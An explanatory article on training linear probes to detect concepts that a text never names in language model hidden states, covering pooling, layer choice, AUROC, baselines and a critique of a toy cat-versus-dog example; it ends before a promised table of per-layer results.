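# Probing language model hidden states for concepts the text does not name

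## How a classifier reads a language model's hidden states

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make this prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call hidden states or activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether it is about a cat. Training the probe does not change the language model.

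Probes can detect properties that no word in the text names. For example, a probe may distinguish a sentence about purring and a litter tray from one about barking and a lead, even though neither contains the word "cat" or "dog". Researchers disagree about how much such results prove, partly because a concept can be missing from a text in several ways.

The method came from research on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers, called probes, to the layers of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 94% at the first block measured to 31% at the last.

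### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "tray" come to depend on the "litter" before it. The other part, a small network that goes by the initials MLP, works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the numbers already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.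 After layer ℓ it is

h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aℓ + mℓ),

where e is the embedding and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's total into a probability for every token that could follow.

From here on, "hidden state" means the residual stream of one token after one layer. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

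In models of this type, attention only runs backwards, so the hidden state of the first word cannot depend on anything that comes later, and only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. The 4,096 positions in the list have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect position 1,207, for example, to represent "cat". A concept may well be spread over hundreds of positions, so a probe takes all 4,096 as input.

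### The procedure

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a small experiment that includes every step of probing. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral concepts, including care, loyalty and authority, on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state.

1. Collect labelled texts. For each concept there were 40 pairs of sentences. One sentence in a pair involved the concept, and the other was neutral but close to it in length, syntax and topic.
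2. Run the language model once on each text and save the hidden states. A single run (a "forward pass") gives all 16 layers.
3. Pick a layer, and reduce the hidden states of the text's many tokens to one vector. Here that vector was their average. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the exercise at every layer.
4. Fit the classifier on part of the data, in this case 32 pairs, or 64 texts. Only the probe's own parameters change. There were 2,049 of them: one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant.
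5. Test the probe on the held-out set, the 8 pairs that played no part in the fitting.

The probe must be tested on held-out texts. With 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training texts, even a random one, so a perfect score on them is not evidence that it has found the concept. Having few examples also makes the fitted weights unstable. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs with replacement 200 times, refitted the probe each time and measured how far its direction moved. The held-out score is also imprecise because there are only eight held-out pairs, and one more mistake among those sixteen texts lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

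A held-out set must also be free of near-copies of the training texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions with about seven true or false answers each. They split the data by question rather than by answer. Otherwise a probe could have scored higher on a test example because it resembled a training example with the same question.

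### Three kinds of probe

The linear probe is the standard choice. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a toy hidden state has three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b = −0.6. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 2.4, −0.4 and −0.4, which add up to 1.6. Adding b gives a score of 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) ≈ 0.73, so the probe assigns a probability of 73% to the concept being present.

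Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that make the correct labels probable. The usual penalty for one text is −log p if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. With natural logarithms, the penalty for the toy text is 0.31 if its label is "present" and 1.31 if it is "absent". As Alain and Bengio note, the sum of these penalties has no local minimum worse than the global one where the search could get stuck, so a linear probe's poor performance is rarely due to the search.

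The difference-of-means direction needs no search. Average the hidden states of the positive examples to get μ₁, average those of the negative examples to get μ₀, and subtract:

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

The score of a new text is d·h, where h is its hidden state and d is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. This method, difference of means, takes little computation and is robust, but it ignores how much the examples vary within each group. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the groups' averages differed by 1 in both. Suppose also that within each group the first number had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second had one of 5. Difference of means weights the two numbers equally, so the noise in the second hides most of the signal in the first. If the values follow bell curves, a random positive example then outscores a random negative one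 only 61% of the time. Dividing each difference by the variance of its number raises this to 92%. Sadeghi and Becker generalize this correction with w = Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. With several thousand dimensions and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so they first add a constant to its diagonal.

A shallow nonlinear probe puts a layer of its own between the hidden state and the score:

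p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Ah + a) + b),

where A is a matrix, a and v are vectors, b is again a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can detect combinations that no weighted sum can, for instance that exactly one of two features is present. It is also far larger. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a nonlinear one with 256 intermediate units has just over a million. The more a probe can compute by itself, the less its success tells us about the hidden state, and researchers use control tasks with random labels to see how much of a score comes from the probe.

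### Why a weighted sum might be enough

The popularity of linear probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version of it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

with one vector for each concept the hidden state encodes. A linear probe then computes w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ. If w stands at right angles to every concept vector except the one for "cat", all the other terms vanish and the score depends on "cat" alone.

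In practice, probe directions overlap. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the directions of the six moral probes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A care probe's score will therefore probably also rise a little on texts about loyalty, and a test with only neutral texts as negatives would not show this.

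More seriously, the plain sum ignores order. In Zhang and McCoy's example, if a hidden state is just the sum of one vector per number, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same hidden state. Yet networks trained to reverse sequences handle both correctly. Zhang and McCoy propose that the network multiplies each item's vector by a vector for its position or grammatical role, then sums the products. A linear probe can still recover which item fills which role. They tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using the hidden state of the final full stop in three large language models. Their construction accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these hidden states. This is good support for the general picture, but the sentences were very regular and a fair amount of the variation remains unexplained.

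Even when a concept lies along a clean direction, the later layers may not use it. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gives the example of a model that assesses job applications. A probe could detect the applicant's gender in the model's hidden states, but this would not show that gender affects the decision. To test that, the researcher needs an intervention, which means altering the hidden state and observing the output.

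### Pooling, and the choice of layer

A text has many tokens but needs one score, so the values computed for each token must be combined, which is called pooling. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) pools the hidden states before applying the probe, while *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) scores every token and then pools the scores. Averaging gives the same result in either order, because the average of the probe's weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. The order does matter when taking the maximum, because the largest value in each dimension of the hidden state may come from a different token, and the resulting vector need not resemble any hidden state the model produced.

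The common rules for combining token scores have different weaknesses. Suppose one token in a text of 200 scores 10 and the rest score 0. The mean is only 0.05, so the concept is easy to miss. The maximum is 10, but with this rule any one of the 200 tokens can cause a false positive. Using only the last token relies on attention having carried the relevant information there. An attention probe learns the rule from the data. A second weight vector q determines how much each token counts, and the score is the sum over tokens t of αₜ(v·hₜ), with the weights αₜ proportional to exp(q·hₜ).

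No rule is best in every case. For true and false answers, Sadeghi and Becker found the last token slightly better than the mean in three models. For positive and negative restaurant-style reviews, the mean was slightly better, perhaps because sentiment is spread over a whole review, though the differences could be due to chance. Max pooling did worse in all six comparisons, but it was at a disadvantage because it had to use a direction estimated at last tokens. EleutherAI, a research group, compared the rules on two collections of datasets. Mean pooling generally did better than the last token on the first collection and worse on the second. Attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly outperformed the mean on the first collection but had no clear advantage over the last token on the second.

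The layer also matters somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker separated true from false answers with an AUROC (a measure explained below) of 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. From three eighths of the way up, the AUROC for any one concept varied by no more than 0.04 between layers in each of their three models. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 mostly small models and found that the best layer depended on the pooling rule. It was early in the network in 61% of runs with mean pooling, but late in 67% of runs that read a special summary token, which some models place at the start of the text. A plausible reason is that averaging can combine information still spread across separate words, while a single token holds that information only after attention has moved it there.

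Most researchers therefore try several combinations of layer, fitting method and token rule. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first picked the five best layers of Llama-3.3-70B, then tried each with every pairing of three ways to fit a direction and three token rules. It settled on a linear probe over hidden states averaged across tokens at layer 33 of 80. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that the best one scored well by luck, so researchers should choose it using different data from the final test. In their comparison of layers, Sadeghi and Becker first picked the best of several directions for each layer using the same held-out data that they scored it on. The comparison came out much the same when they picked the direction on one half of those data and scored it on the other.

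### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It requires a threshold, usually p = 0.5, and it depends on how common the concept is. If 5 texts in 100 are about cats, a classifier that always outputs "no cat" is 95% accurate.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both difficulties. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three positive texts score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and three negative texts score 0.5, −0.3 and −1.0. The positive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.2 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of zero, the negative text at 0.5 is the only error, so accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83.

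Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely for the same classifier. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether sentences from company reports and news articles dealt with environmental matters, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was only 0.864, but the AUROC was 0.969, because the model ranked the sentences well but the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. A linear probe on the same model's hidden states reached an accuracy of 0.945 and an AUROC of 0.985, on a larger set of test sentences. The probe's advantage over the model's own answers is therefore much larger in accuracy than in AUROC. Even with a high AUROC, classifying a single text with the probe requires a threshold, and one that suits company reports may fail on emails.

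### What "absent from the text" can mean

In the strict sense, a concept is unnamed if neither its word nor any inflection of that word appears in the text the model processes. For the concept "cat", the text cannot contain "cat" or "cats" but may contain "purring", "whiskers" and "litter tray". The text can therefore contain a lot of evidence for a concept it never names, so a careful experiment also runs a text baseline, a classifier that receives only the words.

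There is a mathematical limit on what any probe can find. Write x for the text, c for the label and h for the hidden state. The mutual information I(x; c) = H(c) − H(c | x) measures how much of the uncertainty about c disappears for someone who has x. A yes-or-no label that is equally often "yes" and "no" carries one bit of uncertainty, so one bit is the most that anything can reveal about it. The model computes h from x using fixed weights, and computation cannot create information about c that x lacked. For any label attached to texts, therefore,

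I(h; c) ≤ I(x; c).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that the full set of hidden states for a sentence contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This holds if no two sentences produce identical hidden states, which is very nearly certain, because one could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its hidden states. On this view, it is a little absurd to test whether hidden states contain information about the label, since we already know they contain as much as the sentence does.

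The information's accessibility changes from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file written out as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, the word "purring" and the hidden state computed from it may both be enough to determine whether a text concerns a cat. A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers can extract the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes this with a measure of information, relative to a learner with limited data, that processing can increase. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the information that a given family of probes can use beyond what a baseline already provides.

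A probe's average held-out penalty also gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state h carries about the concept c, because I(h; c) is at least H(c) minus that penalty. If the label carries one bit and the penalty averages 0.3 bits, the hidden state holds at least 0.7 bits about the label. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. This is right for measuring the amount of information but not for testing whether the model has made the concept easy to read, since a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the concept itself. Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction is a legitimate target and that it is hard to define.

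How much work the model has to do depends on where the unnamed concept comes from. There are five main cases.

A text can imply a concept without naming it. For example, a mention of purring and a litter tray implies a cat. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's sentences, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The sentence describes a conflict between care and authority but contains neither word.

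Some concepts also have to be computed from the text. "Nine birds sat on the wire and four flew off" implies that five birds remain, but the number five does not appear in the sentence. Single words are poor clues to this number because it depends on how they combine.

Other concepts require knowledge of the world. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, though nothing in its wording shows this. The inequality still holds because the sentence and the facts together determine the label, but the facts have to come from the model's weights.

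An instruction can ask a model to think about a concept, such as a bridge, while it copies out a sentence about a kettle. Only the instruction mentions the bridge. But x in the inequality has to include everything the model has processed, so it includes the instruction too.

Finally, training can put the concept into the weights. Suppose developers train several copies of a model, each to keep a different word secret, and give them all the same prompt. The prompt contains no information about which word a copy is keeping secret, so I(x; c) is zero, but the copies' hidden states may still differ. The inequality no longer applies because the label depends on the model rather than the text, and a probe can find the word even though no reader could work it out from the prompt.

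## Cat: detecting an animal the sentences never name

The documentation of *lmprobe*, a Python library for training probes, has a small worked example whose prompts imply a dog or a cat without naming either. Five prompts suggest a dog, including "Good boy!", "Fetch the ball!" and "Who wants to go for a walk?". Four suggest a cat, including "Purring, stalking, pouncing, scratching" and one about a litterbox.

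The sample code runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the nine prompts and takes the hidden state of each prompt's last token at layer 16 of 32. It then fits a linear probe by logistic regression, using the sigmoid and penalty described above, and applies the probe to two new prompts, "Arf! Arf! Let's go outside!" and "Knocking things off the counter for sport."

The documentation shows probabilities for the two new prompts, but these are code comments that illustrate the output format, not measurements. Even if someone ran the code and the probe got all nine training prompts and both test prompts right, this would be very weak evidence that the probe had found anything to do with cats.

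### Nine points in 4,096 dimensions

Each prompt gives one point h in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The probe needs weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for the dog prompts and negative for the cat prompts. Requiring scores of exactly +1 and −1 gives nine equations with 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any choice of labels as long as no point is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. A linear probe can therefore fit all 2⁹ = 512 ways to label the nine prompts, including wrong ones that label "Good boy!" as a cat prompt.

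This is easier to picture in two dimensions. A straight line can split three points in any of the eight possible ways, unless they lie in a row. With four points at the corners of a square, a line manages 14 of the 16 labellings and fails on the two in which opposite corners share a label. Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is

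C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

When N is at most d + 1, this equals 2ᴺ, so every labelling works. The share that works falls to one half at N = 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 texts for Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe can work well with few training examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* describes spam detectors trained on one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives, instead of just enough to match the number of spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045. The cat example's main weakness is the lack of a proper test.

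### How much a test score can vary

Someone who guesses will get both test prompts right one time in four. By Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, two correct answers out of two give a 95% interval for the true accuracy of 34% to 100%. The interval is about 71% to 87% for 80 correct out of 100 and 76% to 84% for 320 out of 400, so halving the width takes about four times as many texts.

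These intervals assume that the test texts are independent, but a probe that gets one sentence about litter trays right will probably get other sentences about them right too. If 100 test sentences are split into ten themes of ten, and results within a theme have a correlation of 0.3, the sentences are only as informative as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27 independent ones. The interval for a score of 80% then widens to between 62% and 91%.

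Hazenoot and colleagues used the bootstrap, which works for both AUROC and accuracy. They resampled their sentences with replacement 10,000 times, recomputed the score each time, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the scores. They also used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of their 2,000 sentences and testing on the remaining fifth, then rotating until every sentence had been tested once. If the sentences are grouped by theme, the bootstrap should resample whole themes.

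### What else separates the two lists

More test prompts of the same kind would not be enough, because the two lists differ in several ways unrelated to animals.

The most awkward difference is punctuation. The probe takes the hidden state of the last token, which is a punctuation mark in every prompt. All four cat prompts end in a full stop, while three of the five dog prompts end in an exclamation mark or a question mark. A rule that labels a prompt "cat" if it ends in a full stop and "dog" otherwise gets seven of the nine training prompts right. It also gets both test prompts right, since the one about going outside ends in an exclamation mark and the one about the counter ends in a full stop.

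A classifier could also use sentence length. The dog prompts average 4.4 words and the cat prompts 7.25, and labeling anything under six words a dog classifies both test prompts correctly, since they have five and seven words. The baselines in *lmprobe* include a classifier that uses only sentence length, with the comment that it is "surprisingly predictive for some tasks". The lists also differ in voice. Most of the dog prompts are things a person says to a dog or a dog might say itself, while the cat prompts are descriptions without a speaker. The test prompts follow the same pattern.

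The words "purring" and "litterbox" also come very close to naming the cat, since a dictionary could hardly define either without mentioning cats. A classifier that has learned a weight for each of these words can recognize most texts that contain them, even if the model has inferred nothing.

### Choosing the negatives

A dog-against-cat probe's probability for "cat" is one minus its probability for "dog", so it must assign every text to one of the two, even if the text is about a rabbit or has nothing to do with animals. What a probe measures therefore depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones.

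A toy model makes this concrete. Let each hidden state be a sum of vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another:

- cat = animal + pet + feline
- dog = animal + pet + canine
- rabbit = animal + pet + long-eared
- lion = animal + wild + feline
- kettle = kitchen

The table gives each text's score along the difference-of-means direction for three choices of negatives. The cut-off is halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative training texts.

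| Negatives | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Lion | Kettle | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated texts, whose vectors average to zero | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Dogs, rabbits and lions in equal numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 |

When dogs are the only negatives, the features that cats and dogs share cancel out, so the probe scores a lion as highly as a cat and places the rabbit and the kettle exactly on the boundary. With unrelated negatives, nothing cancels, so the "cat" probe detects animals in general. With dogs, rabbits and lions all as negatives, the probe has to rely on the combination of pet and feline. Real concept vectors overlap, so real scores would be messier, but the same cancellation takes place.

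*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows this principle in its concept probes for Llama-3.1-8B. The negative prompts match the positives in meaning but leave out the concept. Some are "hard negatives", which overlap with the concept as much as possible without being about it. The probes also use an average over all tokens, partly to reduce the influence of how a prompt ends.

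### A sound version of the experiment

A better cat experiment could start from twenty themes that suit all four animals, such as a visit from the vet, a thunderstorm or a house move. Ten sentences per animal and theme make 800 sentences, 200 of them about cats. For the vet, one set of four might be:

- She leapt onto the wardrobe and would not come down for the vet. (cat)
- She lay across the doorway and would not get up for the vet. (dog)
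- She thumped her back feet and would not leave the hutch for the vet. (rabbit)
- She lay in the grass beside the pride and would not move for the vet. (lion)

The sentences have the same frame, similar lengths and the same final punctuation. They should also not contain "cat" or its inflections, close synonyms such as "kitten", "feline" and "tabby", or the names of breeds. Checking tokens as well as words is useful because a tokenizer may split "catnip" into "cat" and "nip".

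A few people should then try to guess the animal from each sentence. If they cannot, the clues may be too weak for any probe to detect the animal.

The test should hold out whole themes, such as all forty sentences about the vet, as well as cue words. If "purring" occurs in the training sentences, no test sentence should contain it in any form. A probe that has found the concept should still detect it from clues it was not trained on. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) illustrates the idea with two descriptions of the moon that share no content words: a round, glowing object in the night sky, and "Earth's natural satellite".

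Researchers now often have a language model write such sentences, but a probe can learn the style of the generated text. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that doubling the number of spam emails with generated ones improved the probes about as much as doubling it with real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn that style. At a minimum, the same person or model should write the sentences about all four animals.

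Each round trains on fifteen themes and tests on the other five, so four rounds test every theme once. The layer, pooling rule and penalty must be chosen using only the fifteen training themes.

### Five baselines and what they can show

*lmprobe* includes five baselines that belong in the comparison.

- Bag-of-words counts how often each word occurs in a sentence, ignores the order, and trains a linear classifier on the counts.
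- TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. In 1,000 texts, a word that occurs in 980 of them gets a factor of 0.02, and one that occurs in 20 gets 3.9.
- A sentence-embedding baseline takes its input from a separate network that converts a sentence into one vector.
- A layer-0 probe uses the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP has worked on them.
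- A shuffled-label run repeats the whole procedure with random labels.

The shuffled-label run comes first because it tests the procedure. If the classes in the test set are of equal size, accuracy should be close to 50%, though accuracy on the training texts may well be perfect, as Cover's count implies. A held-out score clearly above 50% points to a mistake, such as choosing the layer on the test set. With 40 test texts and no signal, the best of 32 independent probes would on average get about 66% right. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but a shuffled-label run that includes the choice of layer will reveal it. The run can't detect the punctuation problem, because random labels are unrelated to punctuation too.

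If bag-of-words or TF-IDF does as well as the probe, the words alone are enough, and the experiment is no evidence that the model inferred a cat. This happens with some concepts that matter in practice. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected toxic texts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98, because it could recognise them by slurs and stock attack phrases. It did less well on sentiment, where negative words can express praise, as in "not bad". In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by contrast, a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than an attention probe, even after a search for the best word-count method. It seems impossible to know in advance which pattern a concept will follow.

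A text baseline can also lose for the uninteresting reason that it has to learn what every word means for the task from the labelled examples, whereas the language model has already learned a lot about words in training. The TF-IDF classifier for toxicity reached an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.836 with 500. If the test sentences contain none of the training cue words, bag-of-words will perform close to chance. The sentence embeddings and the layer-0 probe are then the stronger baselines, because both can use the similarity between the vectors for "hairball" and "purring".

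The layer-0 probe has to average over the tokens, because every full stop has the same embedding at layer 0. If the sentences all end in a full stop, a probe on the last token will score 50% however obvious the animal is, and a rise at later layers would show only that attention had carried some information to the end of the sentence. If a layer-0 probe on averaged embeddings already matches the best later layer, the model's layers have added nothing that the test can detect. The blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* describes such a case, in which a sentiment probe scored at the ceiling from layer 0 onwards, so its curve gave no information about where the model computes sentiment.

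The strongest evidence for an inferred cat would be a middle-layer probe that clearly beats the word counts and the averaged layer-0 embeddings on new themes with new cue words. In the vet sentence, "leapt", "wardrobe" and "come down" are each weak clues alone, so a classifier has to combine them. If sentence embeddings do equally well, the result still holds, but the ability is common to good text encoders and not specific to Llama.

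The probe and the bag-of-words classifier should be tested on the same sentences and compared on those where only one of them is right. Suppose the probe gets 80 out of 100 sentences right and bag-of-words gets 74. If the probe alone is right on 14 sentences and bag-of-words alone on 8, the lead is weak evidence that the probe is better, because 22 flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time.

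The probe's errors also help show what it has learned. A probe that rejects sentences about dogs and rabbits but accepts ones about lions has found something like "feline". One that does well on familiar themes and poorly on new ones has probably learned the themes or their vocabulary. If the probe fails everywhere, the first check is to run the same procedure on sentences that contain "cat". If that also fails, something is wrong with the procedure. Otherwise, the model may not infer the animal in the original sentences, the information may sit at a different token or need a nonlinear probe, or there may be too few examples to find it.

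### Objects described without their names

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports the closest published measurement to this design. It tested whether three small language models, given descriptions of 200 everyday objects that omit the objects' names, form a hidden state that predicts each name. Earlier work asked models for the name outright. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), for example, a model sees a few pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description such as "a small very thin pancake", and should answer "crepe".

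Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment gives the model the description followed by "This object is called". It compares the hidden state at "called", layer by layer, with the hidden states the model computes for the right name and ten others of similar length and familiarity to the model. The score is 1 if the right name is the most similar, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on. Random ordering would give an average of 0.27. The baseline is the same comparison with averaged input embeddings, much like the layer-0 probe above. The experiment trains no classifier that could memorise the labels.

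A second test copied hidden states from a run with the description into a run without one and measured whether the right name became more probable. One of the controls instead copied hidden states from the description of a closely related object, as a hard negative.

Together, the two tests met the criteria fixed in advance for all three models and all three kinds of description (a new one, a paraphrase and a dictionary entry), but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The copying effect was clearest when the hidden states of the entire description were copied, which is close to giving the model the description itself. Copying a single token's hidden state halfway up the network had only a weak effect. A third test, which inserted the hidden state into another prompt and had the model put it into words, gave results near chance.

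The prompt also matters, because the model has to predict the animal's name at "called" and is therefore likely to compute it there. Cárdenas Piepereit excluded the top quarter of the layers as evidence, which helps, but a model still might not compute "cat" from a sentence about purring when the prompt doesn't ask for the animal.

### "Cat" neurons

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for "cat" in individual neurons, meaning single numbers that the attention and MLP parts compute. They treated each neuron as a classifier. For each concept, they had a language model write 400 sentences about it and used 1,000 sentences about other concepts as negatives. They ranked the 1,400 sentences by the neuron's activation and computed its average precision, which is the share of positives among the sentences ranked so far, measured at each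 positive sentence and then averaged. A neuron unrelated to cats would score about 400/1,400 = 0.29. They called a neuron an "expert" if it scored above a threshold, usually 0.5.

A single neuron is much less able to fit noise than a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, because a cut-off on one number can produce only 18 of the 512 possible labellings of the nine *lmprobe* prompts. But a neuron that has nothing to do with dogs or cats still has a 1 in 63 chance of separating the five dog prompts from the four cat prompts, so about 65 of 4,096 such neurons would do so by luck. The method therefore needs hundreds of sentences. When Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the search with different samples, about 80% of the expert neurons overlapped, and using more than 300 positive sentences helped little.

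Concepts that people rate as similar tend to share experts. In the largest model, Pythia 12b, the overlap between two concepts' experts had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human similarity ratings, close to the 0.84 between people. Last-layer vectors of the single words reached at most 0.25, but they may have been a weak baseline, since the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. In *ExpertLens* (2026), a later version of the work, the experts also did better than sentence embeddings and the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite hidden states as a few active features.

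But many of these neurons are not specific to cats. Of the experts that "cat", "dog", "horse" and "cheetah" had in common, 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with 8% when "animal" was paired with a random group such as items of clothing. Fedzechkina and colleagues take this as evidence that the model organizes concepts in a hierarchy, which seems right. It also means high activation in a shared neuron cannot distinguish a cat from a dog. Most of the negative examples came from unrelated concepts, so the selection did little to exclude general animal neurons.

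A bigger limitation for unnamed concepts is that the instructions for writing the sentences required the concept's name, so a "cat" neuron may respond mainly to the word. The obvious next test is to select neurons on sentences that contain "cat" and score them on sentences that only imply a cat. The same test would suit other candidates, such as a feature in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B that makes "cat" and "cats" more probable as the next word. That feature is listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of sparse autoencoder features.

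## Ambition and other abstract concepts, tracked through a story

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes on thousands of short texts that imply a concept without naming it. They chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, which are more abstract than "cat" and have less clear boundaries. They then applied the probes to longer stories and recorded the score after every word.

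### Texts with and without ambition

Abdelwahab and colleagues define a concept by a set of features that determine what belongs to it. They informally call a concept "high-level abstract" when it covers many different things. Ambition, for instance, may show in an athlete's training or in a wish for more followers.

To find the features that define each concept, the researchers wrote a draft definition and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, generate examples without seeing the draft. Each researcher labelled the examples, and if the labels relied on a feature missing from the draft, they added it. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal, result or higher status through effort, skill or courage, and envy as resentment or discontent at an advantage that someone else has and the subject wants.

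GPT-4o then wrote the texts in pairs, each modelled on one to three sentences from an old book. There were 30,000 of these templates, all from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. One pair looks like this:

- Template: "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision.
- Ambition present: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.
- Ambition absent: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

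Because both texts follow the same template, sentence structure should not reveal the label. GPT-4o relabelled every text, and the researchers kept only pairs with one positive and one negative label. On hand-labelled texts, GPT-4o was 98% accurate for ambition, 93% for envy and 92% for the other two concepts. The figures for ambition and envy are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had dropped texts on which their four annotators disagreed or were too unsure (37 out of 397 for ambition).

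Finally, they deleted every pair in which either text contained the concept's own word stem or that of a close synonym. For ambition the stems were "ambit" and "aspir", and for envy "env" and "jealous". The remaining texts therefore never name the concept outright, but some still contain strong clues. Two of the five positive texts printed in the paper for democracy contain the phrase "civic engagement". GPT-4o had instructions to avoid words such as "vote", but no filter removed them. Other texts are subtler. In one envy example, no single word means envy, but the speaker wants to wear another man's Olympic gold medal while the crowd cheers the speaker's own name.

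The negative texts had to be irrelevant to the concept, so they could not show its opposite either. Like the unrelated texts in the toy example with cats and kettles, these negatives gave the ambition probe little chance to learn how ambition differs from, for example, hard work.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each of its 1,036 concepts with an antagonist. For example, the antagonist of genuine goal pursuit is reward hacking. A language model wrote stories for both sides of each pair from the same setup. The paper defines a direction by the pair rather than by the concept alone.

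### Accuracy by layer

Abdelwahab and colleagues tested seven models from three families: Llama-3-8B, two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. At each layer they trained five linear probes from different random starts and averaged their accuracy on the held-out fifth of the texts. The table gives results for the last token's hidden state.

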